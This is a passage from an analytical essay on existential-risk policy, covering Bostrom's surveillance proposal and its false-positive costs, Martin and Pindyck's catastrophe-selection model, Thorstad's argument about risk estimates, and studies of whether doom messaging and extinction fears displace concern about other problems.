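If Bostrom's hypothesis is true, the threat of punishment won't deter everyone, so states would have to catch some people while they were still preparing an attack. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software monitors the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also considers locking people up in advance if unreliable indicators gave them more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. If a few great cities had already been destroyed, he expects the public would support jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter.

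Even a ratio of 100 innocent people flagged for each plotter would be hard to achieve. If one American in a million would commit such an attack, there would be 340 plotters in a population of 340 million. A system that identified 99% of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 1,000 would flag 337 plotters and 340,000 innocent people, about 1,000 for each plotter. Reducing that to 100 would require wrongly flagging no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

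Each of those alarms could send armed officers to the home of someone they believe is about to commit mass murder. The officers would probably shoot sooner than on an ordinary visit, so the police would wrongly kill more people, in addition to making wrongful arrests. A policy meant to prevent a catastrophe would then make an ordinary social problem much worse, and the state would still owe each victim's family the same investigation and compensation.

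Responses to a feared catastrophe can do enormous harm. Burgess and his co-authors note that frightening and inaccurate forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy, which caused up to 100 million coerced abortions. Beard and Kemp's extreme example of this "response risk" is a surveillance state built on a speculative fear of widely available weapons.

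Bostrom knows that his proposed surveillance system could help a despot stay in power, but he also expects good surveillance to reduce crime and the need for harsh sentences. He offers no overall judgement on whether to build it. His main argument for acting early is that a government would need years to set up reliable surveillance, but might have only days or hours after a dangerous discovery became public. It could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom accepts that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anybody can use it.

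The system could also increase the danger of war. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens. Stronger control at home might therefore protect a country from lone attackers but make it more dangerous to its neighbours.

Bostrom also lists narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. Governments could leave DNA production to a few closely monitored suppliers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He warns that such measures cover only some of the dangers. But they would do far less damage to ordinary policing, because they involve watching laboratories and suppliers instead of everyone on Earth. They work best while the dangerous materials are still scarce, which is a good reason to adopt them early.

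Policing differs from climate change and war because police misconduct does little to make extinction more likely. However, a badly chosen policy to prevent extinction could greatly increase police misconduct. It makes more sense to count that increase as a harm of the policy than to call policing a risk factor.

### Why the best set may leave out a good project

Dangers with no causal connection can still compete for the same budget, so whether to avert one can depend on the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society may be wrong to avert every catastrophe on a list, even if averting each one passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

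In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption, which is what people have to live on. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and at that date. Consumption starts at 1. They measure wellbeing at each date as −1 divided by consumption, so a loss hurts more when people are poorer, and a total closer to zero is better.

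| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

In an example with two catastrophes, each costing 35% of consumption to avert, the best choice is to avert exactly one, and it doesn't matter which. Each project looks worthwhile on its own because people would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert one catastrophe while the other is still to come. Once they have averted the first, averting the second is worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than the 35% it costs.

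The same example shows why the value of averting one catastrophe depends on the others. If there were only one, people would pay at most 33% to avert it. When they also face a second, they would pay up to 40% to avert the first, because the second would leave them poorer and a further loss hurts poorer people more.

Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that benefits add and costs multiply. It comes from a fuller model in which catastrophes strike at random and can happen more than once, so it doesn't exactly reproduce the table. For each catastrophe, let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up to avert it, and τ the share it would actually cost. A third number, η, describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The benefit B and the cost K, measured in wellbeing, are then:

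B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

For η above 1, society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of:

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

Averting nothing scores 1. The costs multiply because people pay for each new project out of consumption that the earlier projects have already reduced.

Suppose one catastrophe has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, while two others each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. Averting only the first scores 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33, which is more than averting either of the others alone. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the second and third gives the highest score, 1.41. A government that started with the highest-scoring single project and worked down the list would therefore choose the wrong set.

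Martin and Pindyck also try the rule on rough figures for seven dangers: a deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. If η is 2, society should avert all of them except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If η is 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but leave bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. A higher η gives more weight to rare, severe losses, and they assume that a climate catastrophe is much rarer than bioterrorism but far more damaging. They describe their estimates as speculative, so the results offer little guidance on what governments should do. But two people with the same forecasts could reasonably choose different sets of dangers to avert because they use different values of η.

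The problem mostly disappears when the projects are small and few. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of American output, and would reduce the risk only slightly, so a government could judge it by the usual method. A society that spent 15.8% of its income on AI safety, as in Jones's model, would have to consider its other dangers too.

Extinction also fits the model badly, because Martin and Pindyck assume that people go on living and consuming after each catastrophe. If two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other then raises it to 100%. Removing the second danger is therefore worth more once the first is gone. With two risks of 1% each, the two gains are almost equal.

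### When dangers are separable enough to rank

A government can avoid much of the difficulty by ranking policies instead of dangers. Martin and Pindyck similarly treat a policy that would avert two catastrophes as a single project with both benefits. If a treaty made both nuclear war and a reckless AI race less likely, the government would count both benefits. It would also count wrongful arrests as a harm of a surveillance system.

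Officials could then test whether the remaining links matter by ranking the measures on their direct effects alone, and again with low and high estimates of their indirect effects added. If the order stays the same, the dangers are separable enough for that decision. If a plausible estimate of how often hunger leads to war would move a climate measure from the bottom of the ranking to the top, officials would need to study that link before relying on the ranking.

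The best evidence would show how often one kind of disaster has made another more likely, not just that several happened together. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* lists the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Covid and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza among recent shocks that reached many parts of the world's economy and politics, but the financial crisis didn't cause the pandemic. Researchers who look only at ordinary years can also miss a real connection. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* describes "tail dependence", in which the connection between two risks appears only in extreme cases. Food prices and war, for example, might show little connection in most decades and a very strong one in the worst year of a century. Such years are rare, so researchers will also need to study near misses and simulate how governments would cope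 with several shocks at once.

The search for dangerous asteroids would pass this test easily, because neither warming nor war changes an asteroid's orbit. Monitoring wastewater for new germs would probably pass too. A measure to prevent great-power war would fail, because much of its value comes from its effect on other dangers. A government would therefore have to judge it by how much it reduces the total risk.

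## Whether a gloomier estimate strengthens the case for action

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high estimates of existential risk often weaken the longtermist case for reducing it. A species that faces great danger in every century probably has a short future, so any reduction in risk protects less. Most people assume instead that a more likely catastrophe deserves more effort to prevent. By that reasoning, if Hubinger is right that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, the case for acting looks ten times as strong as it would at 1%.

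Thorstad grants most of what longtermists believe. He gives future people as much weight as present ones, treats additional happy lives as good, and ranks actions by expected value. He doubts only that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than work on problems such as poverty. His disagreement with longtermists is therefore mostly about how the risk will change over time.

### Why the size of the risk can cancel out

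Thorstad starts with a model he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets this century's value only if it survives the century, which has a probability of 1 − r. It gets the next century's value only if it survives both, with a probability of (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up all the centuries gives:

value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

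At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings the century itself, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so:

gain = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

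The risk has dropped out of the answer. The table shows why, for a policy that removes a tenth of this century's risk.

| Risk in every century | Rise in the chance of surviving this one | Value of surviving it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 0.02 percentage points | 500v | 0.1v |

When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more danger, but humanity has less of a future to save. In this model the two effects exactly offset each other.

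Removing a tenth of a large risk may be harder than removing a tenth of a small one. But comparing equal cuts in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case for action further, because removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

A tenth of a century's value is still a great deal, equal to a billion lives if 10 billion people live in each century, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. But Thorstad argues that the gain cannot exceed one century's value, and that most projects will achieve far less. An action that removes a trillionth of the risk would be worth a hundredth of one life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

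The same reasoning changes Greaves and MacAskill's comparison. On their cautious figures, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and saves a billion lives, at a dollar each. That assumes humanity lasts a million years if it avoids the catastrophe. If it instead faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, surviving this one adds an average of five centuries, or 50 billion lives. The same spending then saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. Bednets save a life for $4,000, so AI safety would still save more lives per dollar, but only twice as many instead of 4,000 times as many.

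*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) makes a similar correction to a published estimate for biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their methods put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. They assumed the cut would last through all later centuries and nothing else would end humanity first. If the cut lasts only this century and the total existential risk is 1% a century, the cost rises to between $1,800 and $5,000. If the total risk is 20% a century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000.

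The best health charities save a year of life for about $100, so a donor who accepted the gloomy figures should give to them instead. A government might decide differently, because many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

### Bigger futures and longer-lasting protection

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, if more people live in them and live better. If the present century is worth v, and value grows in proportion to time, the tenth century is worth 10v and the hundredth 100v. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.5v if the risk is 20% per century, and 50v if it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the gains are 4.5v and 49,950v. Growth therefore strengthens the case for reducing risk, but far more for optimists than for pessimists, because pessimists don't expect humanity to reach the most valuable centuries.

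Faster growth can produce large gains even on a pessimistic estimate of risk. If settlers spread through space at a constant speed in every direction, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. On that assumption, the gain at 20% risk is 60.5v. Thorstad doubts that humanity will expand this way. Demographers expect the population to shrink eventually, and the expansion would have to begin soon to matter much to a species at such high risk.

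If the value of each century were forever 25% greater than the last, which requires growth of only about 0.22% a year, the expected value of the future would be infinite even with a 20% existential risk every century. Thorstad answers that nothing grows like that indefinitely. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would exceed $10¹⁰⁰ within 11,000 years.

Protection might also last beyond this century, but eliminating all risk for the next five centuries would add only five centuries' value, after which the danger would return. If the risk starts at 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth would add only five-ninths of a century's value. Permanently cutting it by nine-tenths would add 45 centuries' value, but it is hard to imagine an institution founded today still doing this in a million years.

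Some well-known estimates seem to depend on such an institution. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by 1 in 100 million would be worth at least 100 million lives, because Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years. Thorstad points out that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries for all those people to live. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so, it would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. For someone who puts this century's risk at 20%, achieving Bostrom's reduction would therefore mean cutting the risk per century by a factor of about 100,000.

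### The time of perils

Pessimists have a better reply in the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan described such a period, in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. If humanity survives this period, it could have a very long future.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, its future is worth about 10,000v, where v is the value of one century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 2 percentage points to the chance of reaching that future, so the gain is about 200v. This is 2,000 times the gain when the risk stays at 20% in every century.

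The danger might last longer than a century. If it lasts for N centuries and the safe future after them is worth S, Thorstad's formula becomes:

gain = f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first part is the benefit within the dangerous period, which is always less than f × v. The second is the benefit from reaching safety, which shrinks quickly as N grows because people saved from this century's catastrophe still have to survive the other dangerous centuries. The table gives the total gain from a 10% cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% a century.

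| Risk after the dangerous period | 1 dangerous century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Reducing existential risk produces an enormous gain only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, so she has strong reason to spend heavily on surviving until then. The other will be in danger for a year and will almost certainly die before it ends, so she would do better to make her remaining days happy.

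If only this century is dangerous, a gloomier estimate of its risk strengthens the case for action. The gain from a 10% cut is 200v at a risk of 20% but only 20v at 2%. Gloom about later centuries weakens the case. When the danger lasts for several centuries, a higher estimate raises the value of reaching safety up to a point and then lowers it. Over five dangerous centuries, that value peaks at a risk of 20% a century and is less than half its peak at 50%.

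### Whether the danger will pass

Many pessimists already believe in the time of perils. Ord's 1 in 6 is an estimate for the next hundred years, and he hopes that humanity will then reach existential security, so the constant-risk model doesn't describe his view. Thorstad accepts that the hypothesis would rescue the pessimists' argument, but he wants evidence for it. The risk would have to fall from 20% to about 0.01%, a factor of 2,000, and stay there. New technology created the present danger, and later technology will presumably be more powerful.

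Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and tries to make it precise by asking what political unity could achieve. A country with 5% of the world's people bears about 5% of the loss from extinction, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason as that country to prevent it. He thinks even a twentyfold increase is far less than pessimists need. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a government with twenty times the reason to act might reduce the risk by much more or much less than a factor of twenty.

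In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk rises and then falls as economies grow. Some economists think pollution follows a similar pattern, called the environmental Kuznets curve, in which countries pollute more as they begin to grow rich and less once they are rich enough to care about clean air. In Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk is proportional to C^ε ÷ H^β, where C is the output of ordinary goods, H is the output of safety measures, and ε and β show how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk then falls fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of lasting billions of years.

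*High risk, low reward* calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but raises several doubts. Consumption drives climate change, whereas the pessimists' main fears, AI and engineered pandemics, come from advances in technology. Safety research can also create dangers. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it, so Ord opposes developing one. Finally, Aschenbrenner's result assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but pessimists complain that societies spend far too little.

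Another hope is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. Settlement would protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. He is probably too quick to dismiss the protection settlements would give against pandemics and nuclear war. The journey to Mars takes many months, long enough for most infections to become apparent, although someone trying to kill everybody might design a germ that stayed hidden for longer. The pessimist's case for action also depends on the danger ending soon, and settlements that can survive without supplies from Earth may take centuries to build.

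The most important omission is AI. Thorstad explains in a footnote that he will not address the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Many pessimists think humanity will have only one chance to survive the arrival of superintelligence, and that if it does survive, it will have powerful help against later threats.

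Besides passing the test, the AI would have to suppress nearly all the other dangers indefinitely. Without the AI risk, Ord's estimates still leave a risk of about 7% a century. If that risk continued, a 10% cut in this century's total risk would be worth only about 0.2v. An authority capable of suppressing those dangers might have the same drawbacks as MacAskill and Assadi's world government.

The case for action can be strong even if we aren't sure the danger will pass. If someone gives a 10% chance to one dangerous century followed by a risk of 0.01%, that possibility alone adds 20v to the expected value of action. It would add less than the 0.1v from the constant-risk model only if she gave it less than a 1 in 2,000 chance. Thorstad finds the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, but that doesn't make its probability anywhere near as low as 1 in 2,000.

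The large gain comes only from a future that is dangerous now and safe later, so general uncertainty about the risk isn't enough. Suppose she doesn't know whether the risk is 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. Her 10% cut is worth 0.1v in both cases, so her uncertainty adds nothing. The large gain also requires the safe period to last about a million years on average, and nobody has good evidence about whether it would.

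### The stake of people alive now

Even if the danger never passes, people alive today still have a reason to reduce it, and as intuition suggests, that reason grows in direct proportion to the estimated risk. Cutting a 20% risk of extinction by a tenth would save, on average, 160 million of the 8 billion people now living, while cutting a 2% risk by a tenth would save 16 million.

The model with constant risk gives the same result. Its total gain of f × v is the same at every level of risk, but the share that falls within this century equals the risk, r. At 20% risk, a fifth of the benefit comes in this century, compared with one five-hundredth at 0.2%. The more pessimistic people are about every century, the less they should care about the far future and the more, proportionally, about the near future.

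Thorstad concedes that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough that its benefits to people alive today justify it. He has some sympathy for Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. So his argument weakens the separate-priority view where it depends on strong longtermism, but it has little effect on Alexander's appeal to people who expect to be alive when the danger comes. It also has little effect on Shulman and Thornley's programme, because they defend it without relying on the value of future generations.

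### Hopelessness and effort

Thorstad's argument is about how much reducing risk is worth, whereas despair is about whether anyone can reduce it, which is f in his formulas. If f is zero, the gain is zero however much is at stake, so a person who believes a problem is hopeless has no reason to work on it.

A large risk may still be reducible. Even Yudkowsky and Soares campaign for a treaty, because they think governments could still stop the development of superintelligent AI. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 3% is worth as much as raising it from 80% to 82%, provided the same future follows. Terrible odds alone are therefore no reason to give up, because the value of acting depends on how much it would improve them.

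A frightening estimate might still reduce effort if people respond to it by giving up. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly with climate change.

In the largest experiment, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. One intervention presented scientific facts about the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine environmental policies, and said whether they would post a message about eating less meat and dairy on social media. Finally, they could do the tedious task of searching up to eight pages of 60 numbers each, and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each page they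 searched.

The doom message increased sharing by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other intervention. None of the interventions raised belief much. The most effective one, which made climate change feel closer to people's own lives, added 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, so the doom message can't have added more. Average belief was already 85.7, which left little room for an increase.

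The doom message did worse when the response took more effort. People who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. Among those who began with low or moderate belief in climate change, the message also seemed to reduce support for climate policies.

Despair may explain why some interventions reduced tree planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people who have just read about an overwhelming problem may think planting a tree is futile. But these interventions also took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of time or patience. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for completion time. It also seems unlikely that people planted fewer trees because they felt that posting a message was enough, since those willing to share one planted more trees in every group.

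Experts' intuitions are a poor guide here. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results. Neither group's predictions of the effects on tree planting were more accurate than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work.

Fear can also accompany a greater willingness to act. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 interventions among 7,624 American adults. Intentions to act increased most when people were asked to imagine themselves living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. This exercise also made them angrier and more afraid, and raised their sense of the risk. Imagining a good future did not significantly increase intentions to act.

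The word "prevented" may explain the difference from the doom message, since it leads people to imagine that somebody could have stopped the disaster. But the two experiments also differed in other ways. Sinclair and colleagues had participants write about the future instead of only reading about it, then asked whether they intended to take specific actions, such as driving less or donating. Stating an intention takes no effort, whereas the tree task took real work. The researchers also excluded people who denied climate change or its human causes, and those may be the people a frightening message is most likely to put off.

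Telling people that their actions work is not enough either. When Sinclair and colleagues told participants how much various actions reduce emissions, the participants rated those actions as more effective but did not become more willing to take them.

These results apply only partly to existential risk. Both experiments measured responses immediately after a brief task, so they can't show the effects of years of alarming news. They also tested ordinary members of the public online, who weren't in a position to change careers in response to a frightening estimate, as a researcher might. And messages about floods and heatwaves describe harms that people have already seen, unlike human extinction.

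The finding about policy support is probably the most relevant, because most people can't do anything about an engineered virus or an advanced AI system themselves, but they can support or oppose laws. In the 63-country study, the doom message reduced policy support among people who weren't already convinced. The audience for extinction warnings probably includes many more such people than the audience for climate warnings, so a campaign that relied on dread alone might spread widely and still lose the cause some votes.

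## Whether fear of extinction takes attention from other problems

Philip Ball called apocalyptic AI fantasies a distraction, which implies that people would do more about problems such as fraud and deepfakes if they talked less about extinction. Critics have said this since 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial published that year in the journal *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

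The *Nature* editors had other harms from AI in mind. That July, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers made the broader claim in the magazine *Noema* that making extinction by AI a global priority would probably draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They also explained how this might happen, which few critics did. They argued that attention is limited and that people copy one another in deciding what to attend to.

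Fear of extinction could reduce how much people care about other problems, how much attention those problems get in the news and political debate, or how much money goes to them. Each effect needs its own evidence because one can occur without the others. A woman may care about police violence as much as ever while newspapers cover it less, and a city may keep its police complaints office fully staffed in a year when nobody writes about it.

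### Worries about AI

The best evidence about individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the stories would differ in content but not tone. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

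In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

The extinction headlines made people more afraid of extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the third, the rise was 0.12 points, too small to rule out chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run. If people had a limited amount of concern to give to AI, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

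One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the difference was just short of the usual standard for significance. In the third experiment, which had more participants, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

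Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising because existential harm could mean human extinction. Perhaps many people did not take the extinction questions quite literally.

Participants in the experiments could rate every danger as highly as they liked, so nobody had to choose between them. They also read only five headlines, which is very different from reading the news for years. And the experiments compared one worry about AI with another, so we can't tell from them whether someone frightened of AI cares less about policing or war. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about the importance of other social issues, but they don't report the result in the main text of their article.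 In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Narayanan had once made the distraction argument himself. When the article appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He said the argument had not held up, either as a claim about what individuals think or as a claim about what coalitions of campaigners can get governments to do.

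The publicity that followed Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was far greater than anything in these experiments, but worries about AI's more ordinary harms were still widespread afterwards. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post that asked Americans which AI dangers they considered a "high risk".

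| Danger from AI | Share calling it a high risk |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Other polls found the same mixture. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. The gap between 73% and 33% is probably due largely to wording, since a person can be concerned about a danger without thinking the risk is high. In an Associated Press-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under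 human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

These polls would be better evidence if the pollsters had asked the same questions in August. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does compare two years. The share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. If growing fear of extinction pushed out other worries, liberals should now be less concerned about AI's effects on society. The ABC poll suggests otherwise, since 66% of Democrats saw a high risk of greater inequality from AI, compared with 36% of Republicans. Democrats may simply be more worried about AI in general, but that is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry.

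### The finite pool of worry

We have to look outside AI for evidence on whether a new fear displaces concern about an unrelated problem. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews several studies that support this idea. Argentine farmers who became more concerned about climate change became less concerned about politics. In Britain and the United States, concern about the climate seemed to fall during the recession that began in 2008. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, people who worried more about some threats worried less about others.

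Covid was a much harsher test because it killed people every day, kept families indoors and filled the news for months. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compares the answers that 1,858 British residents gave to the same questions about climate change in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, respondents thought climate change just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Respondents had also become slightly more convinced that climate change was real. After three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world, and 33% chose Covid.

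Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that people in the United States, Italy and China did not worry less about the climate as their worry about Covid grew.

War may even increase worry about other dangers. In an autumn 2023 survey, 2,014 Ukrainians reported how far the Russian invasion had changed their lives and how worried they were about suffering bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about such weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that disaster destroys people's sense of safety and makes other threats easier to imagine. But they had no survey from before the invasion, and anxious people might give high answers to both questions, so the war may not have caused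 the difference.

Some evidence still favours Weber's hypothesis. A study in Norway found that concern about climate change fell slightly during the pandemic. In a large European experiment, people who read about Covid or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than people who read only about the climate, though this may be because the climate message raised support rather than because the others lowered it.

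One worry does not seem to displace another much, at least when the older worry is well established. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a permanent concern for many Britons, which would explain why a pandemic displaced it less than the earlier recession had. A newer or less familiar issue, such as bias in the software that police use to predict crime, might be easier to displace. Nobody has tested this directly by showing people warnings of extinction and then asking how much they care about policing, war or poverty.

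### What people talk about

Attention to climate change, unlike worry about it, fell sharply during the pandemic. In the year before March 2020, about 1 in 700 British tweets with a location attached contained the word "climate". Over the next six months the share fell by more than half, according to Evensen and colleagues, while tweets containing "covid" were more than 20 times as common. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) measured an 80% fall in the sharing of climate content on Facebook in the United States as Covid spread that spring. Sharing recovered briefly in the autumn, when wildfires and drought broke records, and then dropped again.

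So Britons still considered climate change a grave threat, though the public had largely stopped discussing it. This could matter even if opinions hold steady, because politicians often respond to what people are talking about. Concern may also fade eventually if people's attention stays elsewhere. In experiments described by CU Boulder (2020), directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth preventing. Leaf Van Boven, the psychologist who led the work, warned that a risk seems less dangerous when people are not thinking about it. The British survey found little sign of such a decline after 14 months, but concern might fall further if people went longer without discussing climate change.

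Covid crowded out only some other subjects. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early poster of the three-country study, examines 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When coverage of Covid rose, coverage of climate change and terrorism fell, but coverage of unemployment and the economy rose. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so journalists writing about it had reason to write about unemployment too.

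If warnings about AI have a similar effect, they should help campaigners against AI's present harms and hurt campaigners on unrelated subjects. A reporter sent to cover a resignation at Anthropic may go on to write about chatbots and jobs, but has less time for a prison scandal. Ball and the *Nature* editors would then be wrong about which causes lose attention, and Richards and his colleagues would be closer to the truth.

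The evidence from 2023 fits the first half of that prediction. Interest in AI extinction rose sharply that spring, after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the Statement on AI Risk. At the end of the year, an AI governance researcher who leaned towards those worried about extinction checked whether attention to present harms had fallen. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had risen, and several critics of the industry were gaining Twitter followers faster than before. In a statistical model, interest in extinction appeared to moderately reduce searches about copyright and moderately increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates are reliable only if no unmeasured events drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so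 they are weak evidence in either direction.

Governments also kept present harms on their agendas. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so it is evidence of the 2023 warnings' effect, not of current policy. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November better supports the critics, since three of its four sessions on risks concerned subjects related to extinction. The organisers replied that countries could deal with bias and misinformation at home or through existing international bodies, but that the largest dangers needed a summit.

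All of this happened before the much greater publicity of September 2026. To find out what that publicity displaced, researchers would have to count news stories about policing, war and AI's present harms before and after Coxon's post. Polls can't replace this count, because the pandemic more than halved discussion of the climate in Britain but hardly changed what people told pollsters.

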